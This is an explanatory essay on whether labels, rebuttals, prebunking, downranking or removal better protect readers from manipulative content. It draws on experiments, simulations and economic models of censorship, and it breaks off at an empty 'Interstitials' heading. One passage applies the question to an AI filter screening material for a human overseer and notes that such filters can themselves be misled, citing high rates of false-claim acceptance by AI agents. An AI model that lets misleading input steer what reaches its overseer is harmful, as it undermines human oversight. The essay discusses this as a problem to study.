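# Labeling, Rebuttal and Prebunking versus Removal as Responses to Manipulative Content

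## The responses to manipulative content and how their effects are measured

Manipulative content is material made to change people's beliefs or choices through deception or pressure rather than good reasons. Examples include invented news stories, doctored photographs, and true facts arranged to mislead. A social network company can remove the material, or leave it up and give readers something that helps them judge it. Large platforms do both. Twitter (now X) began deleting posts that broke its rules in 2017, started showing misleading posts to fewer people in 2018, and was also adding warnings by 2020, according to *A dual typology of social media interventions and deterrence mechanisms against misinformation* (Karami, 2025).

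It is still hard to say whether informing people protects their beliefs as well as removing content does, partly because researchers who study labels and corrections mostly measure what people believe, while those who study removal mostly measure how far content spreads.

### Six responses to one false post

Suppose someone posts this on a social network: "Three nurses at Millbrook Hospital have died from this year's flu vaccine." The hospital is fictional and the claim is false. What a reader sees depends on the response. The responses below are ordered from the one that leaves the most to the reader's judgment to the one that leaves the least.

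In prebunking, she gets a short message or video a week or a month before she sees the post. It may refute the claim itself, if someone has anticipated it, or explain a manipulation technique, such as how a list of deaths without causes can make any medicine look dangerous. Researchers also call this inoculation, by analogy with a weakened dose of a virus. The post itself carries no label, so she has to recognise it on her own. The method also depends on someone guessing correctly in advance what she will see, and *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) notes that prebunking often fails to carry over from one kind of misinformation to another.

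A rebuttal usually comes after she has read the post. She finds a correction underneath it or in her feed the next day, saying that no member of staff at Millbrook has died this year and that the photograph comes from a funeral in another country. The correction gives her reasons, which she can check and disagree with. But she has already taken in the claim, and a false claim can still have some effect on a person's reasoning after it is corrected (psychologists call this continued influence).

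A warning label appears to the reader at the same moment as the post. It is a short notice, perhaps just the words "False information", and gives no reasons, so she has to decide whether she trusts whoever issued it. An interstitial is a warning that covers the post until she clicks through. Facebook and Instagram have used these for posts that fact-checkers had debunked. She learns that someone thinks the post is false before she sees what it says, but she needs only one click to read it.

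With downranking, the network leaves the post up but shows it lower in feeds or less often. For example, a post that would have been fifth in a user's feed might appear two-hundredth. If she scrolls through only forty items, she won't see it, and nothing will indicate that it was downranked. She can still find it by visiting the account that posted it.

Removal makes a post or its source unavailable through a takedown, an account ban or a block on access. A user who read the post before moderators deleted it is left with the claim and no correction, while one who logs on afterwards sees nothing or a grey box. Takedowns often come late. For example, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter removed "Plandemic", a conspiracy video about COVID-19, when it was already viral. Experiments can imitate perfect removal with a never-exposed group, meaning participants who do not see the claim.

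Karami supports the coarse version of this order, classing removal as coercion, downranking as restriction, and labels and other information as persuasion. The finer order is a judgement call. Rebuttal comes below the label here because it gives the reader reasons she can check, but someone who cared more about how much effort each demands of her might swap the two. Platforms also combine responses. During the 2020 US election, Twitter labelled some tweets and turned off likes and plain retweets for them. Reddit puts some problem communities behind a click-through warning and keeps them out of search results.

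Some intrusive responses are hard to notice. Karami rates warnings and account suspensions as highly visible to users and downranking as barely visible, and adds that the wider community may not notice the removal of a single post. Readers can therefore complain about a label they think is unfair more easily than about a removal, because they may never have known that the removed post existed.

The same choice comes up when an AI system has an overseer, the person responsible for supervising, correcting or stopping it. The overseer reads messages, documents and web pages written by outsiders, some of whom may want to mislead. A second AI system, a filter, can screen this material first and warn about, rebut, reorder or delete it, but the material can also mislead the filter. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) tested ten models and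 found that AI agents accepted false claims at rates of up to 96.0%.

### What the studies count

Reach is the number of people who see the Millbrook post. Engagement is what they do with it, such as liking or commenting on it. Sharing is also engagement, but researchers often count it separately because every share adds to reach. Belief is how true people think the claim is, and researchers measure it by asking them, usually with a rating scale.

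Some of these measures are ambiguous even on their own, such as click-through rate. Zubairu, Abdou and Matrawy (2025), in *Evaluation Metrics for Misinformation Warning Interventions*, treat a high rate in one place as a sign that a warning caught people's attention, and in another as a sign that people disregarded it and went on to the content. The right reading depends on whether the click opens the warning or dismisses it, so two studies could report the same rate for opposite effects. The measure they found most often was perceived accuracy, which is another name for belief, followed by the intention to share.

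People's beliefs about a claim also don't reliably predict whether they will share it. *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions*, by Gawronski, Nahon and Ng, describes a study in which American Democrats and Republicans looked at true and false political information. Participants distinguished true items from false ones quite well when asked whether each was true, but when asked what they would share, they were as willing to share the false items as the true ones. They did set a higher bar for sharing an item than for believing it. So a label could persuade every reader that the Millbrook claim is false and still do little to slow its spread.

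People who say they intend to share something may not do so. *What do we study when we study misinformation?*, a review of 759 studies from 2016 to 2022 that presented people with misinformation, found that 78% measured belief, 18% measured the intention to share, and under 2% measured any behaviour. The only study of offline behaviour timed how fast people tapped keys in a laboratory. Fewer than 7% of the studies reported any delay between the false claim and the measurement, and the typical claim was a sentence or two of text, so most of this evidence concerns what people believe immediately after reading a short claim.

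### Discernment and general scepticism

Experiments need to measure belief in true items as well as false ones, because labels can reduce both. In a hypothetical experiment, people see a mix of true and false headlines. Without labels, they accept 70% of the true headlines and 40% of the false ones. With labels, they accept 60% and 30%. Belief in the false headlines has fallen by 10 points, or a quarter, but belief in the true ones has also fallen by 10 points, so the gap between the two is still 30 points. The labels have made people more sceptical in general without improving their discernment, which is the ability to tell true items from false ones. If the labels had lowered acceptance of the false headlines to 30% and left the true ones at 70%, the gap would have grown to 40 points, and discernment would have improved.

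*How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work* (Guay, Berinsky and colleagues, 2023) points out that true news is far more common than false news, so a response that lowers belief in both can do more harm than good. In a feed of 95 true items and 5 false ones, a ten-point drop in belief in every item means that the reader, on average, wrongly rejects 9.5 more true items and rightly rejects 0.5 more false ones. Some propagandists may want this general scepticism, since it suits them as well as belief in a particular lie.

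Guay and colleagues recommend discernment as the main outcome, measured as the average rating of true items minus the average rating of false ones. They also want researchers to report the two averages separately, because a response that raises belief in everything and one that lowers it can produce the same difference. Subtracting the averages involves a value judgement that believing a true item is as good as believing a false one is bad. Researchers who disagree can change the weights if they declare them in advance. As of 2022, only 45% of the 759 studies in the review had shown people both true and false items, and fewer than 7% had reported discernment.

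Signal detection theory, which psychologists first developed for experiments on perception, offers a more careful way to separate the two effects. Batailler, Brannon and colleagues, in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, apply it to news. Sensitivity, written d′, is how far apart true and false items sit in the reader's mind. Response bias, written c, is how convincing an item has to seem before she accepts it, so a higher c means a stricter reader. Both come from the hit rate H, the share of true items that she judges true, and the false-alarm rate FA, the share of false items that she judges true:

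d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the mean of the normal curve, measured in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes about 0.52 and 30% becomes about −0.52.

| | True items accepted | False items accepted | Gap | Sensitivity (d′) | Response bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without labels | 70% | 40% | 30 points | 0.78 | −0.14 |
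| With labels, if people only grow more sceptical | 60% | 30% | 30 points | 0.78 | +0.14 |
| With labels, if people grow more discerning | 70% | 30% | 40 points | 1.05 | 0 |

The plain gap and d′ agree in this table because the numbers are tidy, but they can differ. A very strict reader who accepts 19% of true items and 5% of false ones has a d′ of about 0.77, almost the same as before, but her gap shrinks to 14 points.

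Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, make this objection to the kind of measure that Guay and colleagues recommend. They modelled people rating headlines from 1 to 7, held the real ability to tell true from false constant, and varied only how people used the scale. The gap between average ratings of true and false headlines was 0.997 when raters spread their answers over all seven points, but 2.180 when they gave mostly 1s and 7s. Higham and colleagues prefer a measure that amounts to the chance that a random true item gets a higher rating than a random false one, which hardly changed across the same cases. The mathematics looks sound. It is less clear how often the problem overturns a published result, but it is a reason for caution when a study reports better discernment from average ratings alone.

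Gawronski and colleagues add another factor, myside bias, which is the tendency to require less evidence for claims that suit one's existing views. A reader who already distrusts vaccines needs less evidence to believe the claim about Millbrook. A response could lower her belief by reducing this bias alone, but an experiment would not detect this effect if it ignored which side each headline favours.

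### False content and misleading content

The Millbrook post is an easy case because it is plainly false. If a nurse at the hospital had instead died in a car crash two days after her flu vaccination, the headline "Nurse, 34, dies two days after flu jab" would be true, but readers might still come away with much the same belief. A fact-checker could not honestly mark the headline false, and a rebuttal would have to mention the car crash rather than deny anything.

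Some researchers call this paltering, meaning misinformation that is not literally false. *A focus shift in the evaluation of misinformation interventions* (2023) warns that a response may work on one type of misinformation and fail on another. The field's definitions do include misleading content. *The Phase Model of Misinformation Interventions* (2025) cites a survey of 150 experts in which 43% defined misinformation as "false and misleading information", and another 30% used the same words but added that people spread it unintentionally.

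Experiments mostly test responses to false content. The review of 759 studies can't be used to measure how strong this tendency is, because it excluded studies of misleading claims that were not clearly inaccurate. But in Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation*, one of the researchers behind a large study of Facebook says that the literature has "almost universally overlooked" information that is merely biased. That study, by Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand, used survey results and AI to estimate how more than 13,000 Facebook posts affected willingness to take a COVID-19 vaccine. Misleading posts that fact-checkers had not flagged were less persuasive than flagged misinformation but far more widely seen (MIT Sloan, 2024). In total, the unflagged posts had 46 times the impact of the flagged ones, according to Knowledge at Wharton. These are model estimates, and Facebook's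 own efforts against flagged posts may partly explain their small audience. Even so, the size of the gap suggests that a response that works only on outright falsehoods could leave most of the harm in place.

### Why labels and removal are hard to compare

The harm a post does depends on how many people see it and how much it changes each person's mind. Labels, rebuttals and prebunking mainly affect how much a post changes people's minds, while downranking and removal affect how many people see it.

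Say a million people would see the Millbrook post and 5% of them would come to believe it, creating 50,000 new believers. A label that halves the post's persuasive effect would reduce that number to 25,000, and so would removing the post after half a million people have read it. But a study of the label would report that belief fell from 5% to 2.5%, while a study of the removal would report half a million fewer views. Readers couldn't tell from those two results that both responses prevented the same number of people from believing the post.

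*Review of social science research on the impact of countermeasures* covers 223 studies, the latest from around 2021. Three quarters tested ways of telling people that content was false, mostly fact-checks, and 30% tested labels (some did both). Belief was the most common main outcome. None of the studies examined account bans, which the review calls the platforms' most prominent countermeasure. Research is distributed this way because experiments on fact-checks are easy to run and publish, while platforms rarely reveal how they have changed their ranking. When platforms remove content, they often remove it from researchers' data as well, so outsiders cannot work out who had seen it.

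Researchers who study removal tend to rely on data that the platform leaves visible. *The efficacy of Facebook's vaccine misinformation policies and architecture* (2023) compared trends before and after Facebook began to remove vaccine misinformation. Facebook removed some antivaccine content, but overall engagement with such content did not fall. Engagement counts do not measure belief, so the study leaves open whether the policy changed what Facebook's users believed about vaccines.

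## What theory predicts about informing and removing

Few studies measure how removal affects belief, so much of the case for and against it rests on argument. In *Social Evidence Tampering and the Epistemology of Content Moderation*, the philosopher Keith Raymond Harris (2024) leaves free speech aside and asks whether removing misinformation from social media helps people to know things.

### What removal does for knowledge

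On a common account in philosophy, a person knows something if it is true, she believes it, and her belief is warranted, meaning roughly that it rests on more than luck. Harris argues that removing manipulative content can help with all three conditions.

The most obvious benefit of removal is that people form fewer false beliefs. Harris's example is Edgar Maddison Welch, who fired shots in a pizza restaurant in Washington, D.C., days after watching YouTube videos claiming that Democratic politicians ran a child sex trafficking ring from there. If YouTube had taken the videos down in time, he would probably never have believed the story. But Harris picked Welch because his case is unusually clear. Many other people who professed to believe the story did no more than leave the restaurant bad reviews, so it is doubtful that they really believed it. Welch's case is good evidence that removal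 can prevent a dangerous false belief, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

Removal can also protect belief in things that are true. Someone who worries about deepfakes may stop trusting video altogether, but she has less reason to if she is confident the platform removes fakes quickly. Removal can protect warrant too, because reading news reports is a reliable way to form beliefs only while few of the reports are invented. Harris also raises a problem for prebunking that applies to labels too. Repetition makes a claim easier to process, and people then find it more credible, even if they didn't take it seriously at first. He thinks this may favour measures that reduce exposure.

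Some of these benefits depend on what users think of the moderators. Users who suspect that moderators miss a lot will keep distrusting accurate content, while those who trust the moderators may give too much credit to whatever they miss. The second problem resembles the implied truth effect found in labeling experiments, where people believe unlabeled items more when other items carry warnings. Harris doesn't think this defeats the case for removal, because a platform that has identified one false video can find the copies automatically, so removal should work best on the content that most people see. Some banned users also move to less moderated sites where misinformation is more concentrated, but he considers this too rare to cancel out the overall drop in false beliefs.

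### What removal does to the evidence that remains

Harris's main objection concerns what readers learn from other people's reactions. Most people can't judge for themselves whether a drug works against a new virus, so they look at what doctors and scientists say. Suppose nearly all of these experts correctly think that a certain drug is useless and has serious side effects, but a few disagree loudly. A platform that deletes the dissenters' posts removes false claims, but a user who knows about the deletions can no longer tell whether the experts agree or whether the moderators have only made it look that way.

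An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose the experts a reader can see unanimously back a claim 90% of the time when it is true and 10% of the time when it is false. A reader who starts out 50% confident in the claim should become 90% confident after seeing agreement. If moderators with no expertise hide the dissent in half of the cases where there is any, readers will see agreement for 95% of true claims and 55% of false ones, so agreement should make them only 63% confident. If the moderators hid dissent only when the dissenters were wrong, agreement should make readers slightly more confident than it did without moderation (91%).

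So a lot depends on how well moderators handle hard cases. Readers can't easily judge this when an item has been removed, because they can't inspect it. If the item is labeled instead, they can at least look at it and decide whether the moderator was fair.

Harris goes further and argues that a realistic possibility of mistakes by moderators is enough to weaken readers' warrant, even if the moderators make none. On its own, this argument would also apply to newspapers and journals, where editors and referees control what readers see, yet few people think these are useless as evidence. Harris would reply that scientists are competent and review each other's work, while moderators often lack expertise and nobody reviews their decisions. He also accepts that a third party can sometimes improve someone's evidence, as when a parent screens what a child hears. His argument therefore seems strongest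 against inexpert moderation that nobody checks.

There is little evidence that people actually become suspicious. Harris relies on a study of distrust during the COVID-19 pandemic, whose participants had already been labelled conspiracy theorists. He points out that mainstream philosophers of science also say a consensus is worth less when people aren't free to dissent. That makes the suspicion more reasonable, but it doesn't show how many ordinary users share it.

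Harris says labels are arguably better than removal, but he gives no overall verdict. He says downranking can raise the same doubts as removal about what other users really think. He also notes that platforms will keep removing hate speech and calls to violence whatever they do about misinformation, so some of the suspicion would exist anyway.

### What readers conclude from silence

*State Censorship* (Shadmehr and Bernhardt, 2015) presents a model in which a ruler can stop the press from reporting a story, and a fully rational citizen decides whether to revolt. The citizen never sees the suppressed story, but she knows that the ruler has a motive to hide bad news. When no news appears, either journalists found nothing or they found something bad and the ruler suppressed it, so she should treat silence as mildly bad news.

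This limits how much the ruler can usefully hide, even if censorship takes no money or effort. In a simple example, every story has a score between −1 (disastrous for the ruler) and +1 (excellent), all scores are equally likely, and the press uncovers 75% of stories. Under Shadmehr and Bernhardt's formula, the ruler suppresses every story below −1/3, and a citizen who hears nothing estimates the score at −1/3. He lets the press publish a story that scores −0.2, because silence would make the citizen suspect something worse. If the press uncovers 96% of stories, silence looks even more suspicious, and he suppresses only stories below −2/3.

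Shadmehr and Bernhardt also find that, if censorship has any cost, the ruler would gain by committing to censor slightly less than he otherwise would. When he decides whether to censor a single story, he treats the citizen's suspicion as fixed. But if she knew he had committed to censoring less, she would be less suspicious when no news appeared. A platform might get a similar benefit by publishing a narrow removal policy and sticking to it.

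People can also stop listening. *Government Control of the Media* (Gehlbach and Sonin, 2008) models a government that uses a television station to persuade citizens to take some costly action, such as joining a rally. Citizens know how biased the station is and decide whether to watch. For example, let the action cost 1 and return 2 in good times and nothing in bad times, with a 40% chance of good times. If the station reports good times whenever they occur and also during a third of bad times, the news is worth half as much to citizens as honest news, and half as many of them watch. If it does so during two-thirds of bad times, the news is worth nothing to them. The model is about slanted reports rather than missing ones, but a feed with deletions can lose its audience in the same way.

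Some censors may therefore prefer to leave a way round. Heo and Zerbini (2026) find in *Segment and Rule* that a regime can get more compliance from a firewall that is easy to get past than from full censorship. Opponents take the trouble to read independent news and comply when it is favourable to the regime, while supporters stick to state propaganda. An interstitial is a little like such a firewall, since readers who distrust the platform can click through and check. The parallel is loose, though, because the regime wants people to comply whether or not their beliefs are accurate.

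Real readers may not be this alert. They can't draw conclusions from removals they never notice. Secret removal avoids the suspicion, but leaves readers defenceless if the moderators are wrong. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, gave people in China access to an uncensored internet and tracked them for 18 months. Free access alone didn't lead them to seek out politically sensitive information, although temporary encouragement produced a lasting increase. People who drew strong conclusions from silence would presumably have been curious about what they were missing, so real readers probably infer less from silence than readers in the models do.

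### A prompt label against a late removal

Real takedowns come after some people have read the post, though the discussion so far has mostly treated removal as complete. Suppose a false post will reach 1,000 readers and 30% of them would believe it, which makes 300 believers if nobody intervenes. The 30% is an assumption. Suppose also that a label cuts belief by 27.6%, as in experiments on warning labels, and that a slow response arrives after 80% of the views, as in research on live platforms.

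| Response | Believers if it is instant | Believers if it comes after 80% of the views |
|---|---|---|
| Label | 217 | 283 |
| Removal | 0 | 240 |

With an instant label, 217 of the 300 people who would otherwise believe the post (72.4%) still believe it. Late removal comes after 800 people have read the post and 240 of them have believed it, but it keeps the other 200 from seeing it. With a late label, those 240 still believe the post, and so do 43 of the last 200 readers.

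A prompt label therefore beats a late removal, but only a very late one. If a label cuts belief by a fraction r and arrives after a share s of the views, removal after a share t of the views leaves fewer believers whenever

t < 1 − r × (1 − s)

If r is 27.6% and the label is instant, removal is more effective as long as it happens before 72.4% of the views have occurred. If the label arrives after half the views, that threshold rises to about 86%. Removal is always more effective when it happens at the same time as the label would.

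The case for labeling here depends on it being much faster than removal. It could be, because a mistaken label does less damage than a mistaken takedown, so a platform can reasonably label a post on weaker evidence. But both responses require someone to spot the post and decide that it is false, which takes time. Neither helps people who have already read the post, although a rebuttal sent to them might.

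### When a label is the best choice

Moderators and filters also flag honest items by mistake, and in those cases a label may do better than removal because readers can still see the item. The simple model below was derived for this comparison rather than taken from the literature. It assumes linear losses, so misleading twice as many people is twice as bad.

Let TP be the number of manipulative items flagged and FP the number of honest items flagged. A manipulative item would convince a share b of its readers, and each person convinced suffers or causes harm H. Each honest item that a reader disbelieves or never sees costs L. A label cuts belief in manipulative items by a fraction r_f and belief in honest items by a fraction r_h. If every item has the same number of readers, the loss per reader is:

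Doing nothing: TP·b·H

Removal: FP·L

Labeling: (1 − r_f)·TP·b·H + r_h·FP·L

Dividing everything by FP·L leaves one quantity that matters, the harm from doing nothing relative to the harm from removing everything flagged:

x = TP·b·H / (FP·L)

The three losses become x for doing nothing, 1 for removal, and (1 − r_f)·x + r_h for labeling. Labeling beats doing nothing when x is greater than r_h/r_f, and it beats removal when x is less than (1 − r_h)/(1 − r_f). It is the best choice only when both hold:

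r_h/r_f < x < (1 − r_h)/(1 − r_f)

For example, if b stays at 30%, r_f stays at 27.6%, and a label cuts belief in honest items by 10%, the range runs from 0.36 to 1.24. If H and L are both 1, the losses for 100 flagged items are as follows.

| Flagged items | x | Doing nothing | Labeling | Removal | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 manipulative, 10 honest | 2.70 | 27.0 | 20.5 | 10.0 | Removal |
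| 60 manipulative, 40 honest | 0.45 | 18.0 | 17.0 | 40.0 | Labeling |
| 30 manipulative, 70 honest | 0.13 | 9.0 | 13.5 | 70.0 | Doing nothing |

Even when labeling is the best option here, it improves on doing nothing by only 1 unit in 18. If each person misled did ten times as much harm, x in the middle row would rise to 4.5 and removal would be best. Accurate flagging and high stakes both favour removal, while labels work best when flags are unreliable and the harm is moderate.

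In this model, a label is worth using only if it improves discernment. When r_f and r_h are equal, both ends of the range are 1, so a label is never better than both removing the items and leaving them alone. A label that cuts belief in everything by a quarter has the same effect as hiding every flagged item from a random quarter of readers. If hiding the items does more good than harm, it would be better to hide them from everyone, and if it does more harm than good, it would be better to hide them from no one.

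Discernment here means a proportional difference rather than a gap in percentage points. In the earlier example of labels that only made people more sceptical, the gap didn't change, but belief in the false headlines fell by 25% and belief in the true ones by about 14%. The model therefore still gives those labels a narrow range, from 0.57 to 1.14.

A label uses the same words on manipulative and honest items, so it isn't obvious why it would reduce belief in manipulative items more than in honest ones. Readers would have to add something themselves, such as knowledge of the subject or suspicion about the source. A notice that gives reasons should help, because readers can see when the reasons don't fit an honest item.

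The model omits spread, delay, learning and backlash. People pass items on, so a response that stops an item also protects readers further down the chain. Delay can make removal much less effective. Readers might get better at spotting manipulation by seeing labeled examples, and removal gives them no such practice. Backlash includes the suspicion that Harris describes and any extra trust that readers place in items without labels.

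### Simulations of combined measures

Simulations can account for spread and delay. *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation* (Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues, 2022) fits a model to about 10.5 million Twitter posts from 454 bursts of misinformation during the 2020 US election. The model is based partly on models of infectious disease in which a few people infect many others. In each five-minute step, accounts that post about a story expose their followers to it, which leads to more posts in the next step, while interest gradually fades.

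Removing everything about a story within 30 minutes cut the total number of posts by 93.8%, and removing it after four hours cut the total by 55.6%. These estimates are generous because they assume that Twitter catches every story and immediately stops all posting about it. The posts came from keyword searches, so removal on this scale would probably also take down posts that disputed the claims. Bak-Coleman and colleagues themselves doubt that a platform could easily remove more than a small fraction of misinformation.

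Weaker measures were surprisingly effective in simulations. The researchers simulated a "circuit breaker", which slows a story's spread without deleting it, for example by no longer recommending it. Reducing a story's tendency to spread by 10% after four hours cut posts by 45.3%. They also simulated nudges, such as prompts to think about accuracy, by shrinking the effective audience of every account that posted. A 10% nudge cut posts by 26.4% and a 20% nudge by 40.3%, because when someone decides not to post, the posts that would have followed are also prevented.

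The timing example above leaves out this compounding because it fixes the audience at 1,000. A label that made people less willing to share would protect more readers than the example suggests. But it would have to change what people share as well as what they believe, and people don't reliably avoid sharing what they think is false.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues then combined modest versions of several measures. In this scenario, circuit breakers applied to 5% of content after two hours and cut its tendency to spread by 10%. Twitter removed a fifth of that content after four hours. A nudge cut sharing by 10%, and accounts that Twitter had already banned stayed banned. Twitter also banned verified accounts and those with over 100,000 followers after they spread three false stories. Together, these measures cut posts by 53.3%. A more aggressive version cut them by 63.0%, using a 20% nudge, faster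 and stronger circuit breakers on 10% of content, and a ban threshold of 50,000 followers.

The modest package achieves almost as large a reduction as removing everything after four hours, while taking down only about 1% of the content. Because circuit breakers and takedowns affect so few stories, the nudge and the account bans must produce most of the reduction. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to avoid mass deletion, but the simulation doesn't test labels separately or measure belief. The researchers also couldn't test the package experimentally on Twitter, although the simulation's totals without any intervention came close to the real ones.

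The bans in the package may also be less effective than they look. In *If It Looks Like a User*, Verdolotti, Nogara and colleagues (2026) built a simulator based on about 820,000 posts and reshares from Italian Twitter discussions of COVID-19 vaccines. They ran it on 30 artificial networks of 50,000 users each and banned five top spreaders on day 186 of 306. They estimated the effect in two ways. One was to delete those users' later activity from a finished run, as researchers often do with real data. The other was to ban them during the run, so that everyone else could react.

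The finished-run method overestimated the benefit of banning users. With the best way of choosing whom to ban, it predicted that low-quality content would fall by 7.5 percentage points as a share of daily activity, but the live ban reduced it by only 5.9. The remaining users reshared other low-quality content, which offset about 21% of the predicted reduction. With the second-best way of choosing, the offset was about 12%, a result of borderline statistical significance.

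Bak-Coleman and colleagues' model treats each burst of misinformation separately, so people who no longer see a banned account's posts can't turn to a different false story. The model therefore probably overestimates the effect of bans somewhat. The 21% figure may not apply to the US election, because it comes from banning five accounts in a simulation of one country's vaccine debate. That simulation, by Verdolotti and colleagues, also left out newly created accounts, so banned users could never return under another name.

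## Experiments on warning labels

In most experiments on warning labels, researchers recruit people online and show them a series of true and false headlines laid out like Facebook posts. The control group sees the headlines without warnings, while the other participants see the same headlines with a warning on most or all of the false ones. Everyone then rates how accurate each headline is or says whether they would share it, and the difference between the groups is the effect of the label.

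*Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) pooled 21 experiments on warning labels, with 14,133 participants in total. Participants answered questions about accuracy in ten of the experiments and about sharing in the other eleven. Sixteen of the experiments were spread across eight recruitment sites, so the results probably don't depend on one unusual pool of volunteers.

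The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024) reports that labels reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%, relative to the control group. So if 40 in 100 people believed a headline without a label, about 29 in 100 would believe it with one.

Martel and Rand found that warning labels work even on people who distrust fact-checkers. A common worry is that labels only work on people who hardly need them, since conservatives in the United States share more misinformation than liberals and trust fact-checkers less. Martel and Rand measured this trust with eight survey questions. Among participants with a trust score of zero, labels cut belief by 12.9% and sharing by 16.7%. In the least trusting quarter of participants, belief fell by about 20%, according to *Fact checks work* (Reynolds, 2024).

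Among people who completely distrust fact-checkers, warning labels lose more than half of their effect on belief but only about a third of their effect on sharing. The two figures come from different experiments, so the comparison is loose, but it fits one of Martel and Rand's explanations, that people worry about their reputations. Someone who thinks fact-checkers are biased may still expect her friends to see the label and think less of her for sharing the headline. Martel and Rand also suggest that some people exaggerate their distrust for political reasons, and that a label may lead even people who distrust its source to reconsider the headline.

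### What the label says

An earlier review, *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective* (Martel and Rand, 2023), concludes that the size of a label's effect depends on its design and on the content it is attached to. Researchers were able to compare two early designs from Facebook. In December 2016 the company began marking debunked stories as "Disputed", and in April 2017 it put general tips for spotting false news at the top of users' feeds.

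A month later, *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, by Clayton, Blair and colleagues, tested versions of both, along with a blunter tag that read "Rated false by Snopes.com and PolitiFact". Most of the 2,994 American participants saw nine political headlines, six of them false. In the tagged conditions, four of the false headlines carried a tag. Participants rated 29% of the false headlines as somewhat or very accurate without any warning, 19% with the "Disputed" tag, and 16% with the "Rated false" tag.

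These results also show why percentage reductions from different experiments are hard to compare. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (not at all accurate) to 4 (very accurate), and the same answers give very different percentages depending on the scoring method.

| Way of scoring the same answers | No tag | "Disputed" | "Rated false" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average on the scale from 1 to 4 | 1.96 | 1.73 (12% lower) | 1.62 (17% lower) |
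| Same average with the scale shifted to run from 0 to 3 | 0.96 | 0.73 (24% lower) | 0.62 (35% lower) |
| Share of headlines accepted as accurate | 29% | 19% (34% lower) | 16% (45% lower) |

The 27.6% in the pooled experiments is good evidence that labels work. But none of these percentages is the single correct one, and it would be a mistake to rank the 27.6% against a figure from a study that scored answers differently.

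The general warning did much worse than the tags. It lowered the average rating of false headlines by 0.08 points on the four-point scale, and that of true headlines by 0.12. Although the warning came with advice on identifying false information, participants seem to have taken it as a reason to doubt everything a little. If discernment changed at all, it got slightly worse. Showing the general warning first didn't make the tags more effective.

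Neither tag measurably reduced people's willingness to share, which seems to contradict the 24.7% reduction in the pooled experiments. The order of the questions may explain the difference. Clayton and colleagues asked each participant about both accuracy and sharing, and someone who has just thought about whether a headline is accurate may already be more careful about sharing it, whether or not it has a label.

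One group of 433 people in this experiment rated the claims without seeing any headlines. Clayton and colleagues report that their estimates are substantively identical when this group serves as the baseline, which implies that people who saw a false headline with a tag believed it less than people who had never seen the headline. This would be a remarkable result for labels if the group were a good stand-in for perfect removal, but it is a poor one because the question itself showed people the claim, with no hint that anyone had checked it.

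### Who issues it

In *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, Horne (2024) kept the posts the same and varied who had supposedly issued the warning. He showed 2,049 American Facebook and Twitter users eight posts each, half of them false. Depending on the group, the false posts carried no label or one attributed to the platform, other users, fact-checkers or an AI tool.

All four kinds of label reduced trust in the false posts. The AI label reduced it most, by a modest margin, followed by those from fact-checkers, other users and the platform. All the labels except those from other users also significantly affected willingness to share. The AI label was more effective than the others only among participants who distrusted news organisations.

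Horne's findings are not enough to show that platforms should attribute their labels to AI. He cites one earlier study in which labels from fact-checkers deterred sharing better than labels from AI, and another in which labels from fact-checkers, the public and algorithms were equally effective among liberals. His participants were also younger and more liberal than average, and most of them had little trust in news media. A reasonable reading is that people respond to labels from nearly any source, and that the best source depends on whom the reader already distrusts.

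Giving reasons for a label may matter about as much as who issued it. *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media* compared bare flags with written notes explaining why a post was misleading. On a scale from 0 to 1, participants' trust averaged 0.57 for flags from other users, 0.59 for flags from experts and 0.63 for the notes. The difference was small, though larger among supporters of Joe Biden than among supporters of Donald Trump, and it concerns trust in the fact-check rather than belief in the post. Still, its direction is consistent with readers liking to have something they can check.

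### Labels on AI-made content

A label can also describe how an item was made without saying whether it is true. Several companies now label AI-generated images this way. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared such labels with labels about an image's potential to mislead, in two experiments with 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading.

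Every label reduced belief in what the post claimed. In the first experiment, "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, "False" by 0.23 and "Manipulated" by 0.27. Of the differences between these labels, only the one between "AI-generated" and "Manipulated" was statistically significant. In the second experiment, a label saying that the image was AI-generated and could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34. If answers follow a normal curve, a drop of 0.25 standard deviations moves the average reader to about the 40th percentile of people who saw no label.

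The "AI-generated" label had little effect on whether people said they would share, like or comment on the post. This makes sense if they took the label as a neutral description, since people often share AI images for fun. But it means the label does little to stop a misleading image from spreading.

Labeling a written argument as the work of an AI or a human expert may not change how persuasive it is. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student-athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model wrote it, others that a human policy expert did, and the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Although 92% of those who saw a label believed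 it, the labels did not significantly change how persuasive the messages were.

The two results are compatible. A picture of an event is evidence only if a camera took it, so learning that AI made the picture removes most of its force. An argument about college sports is equally good or bad whoever wrote it, so readers who ignored the label were arguably being reasonable. But an AI-written argument that misleads by leaving things out would probably also keep its effect when labeled.

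Labels about authorship can also reduce trust in honest content. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* found that such labels made readers doubt true headlines, and even human-written ones, because readers assumed that AI had produced the whole story. Wittenberg and colleagues used only misleading images, so their experiments didn't measure how much a label would reduce belief in an accurate AI-made illustration.

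### Interstitials

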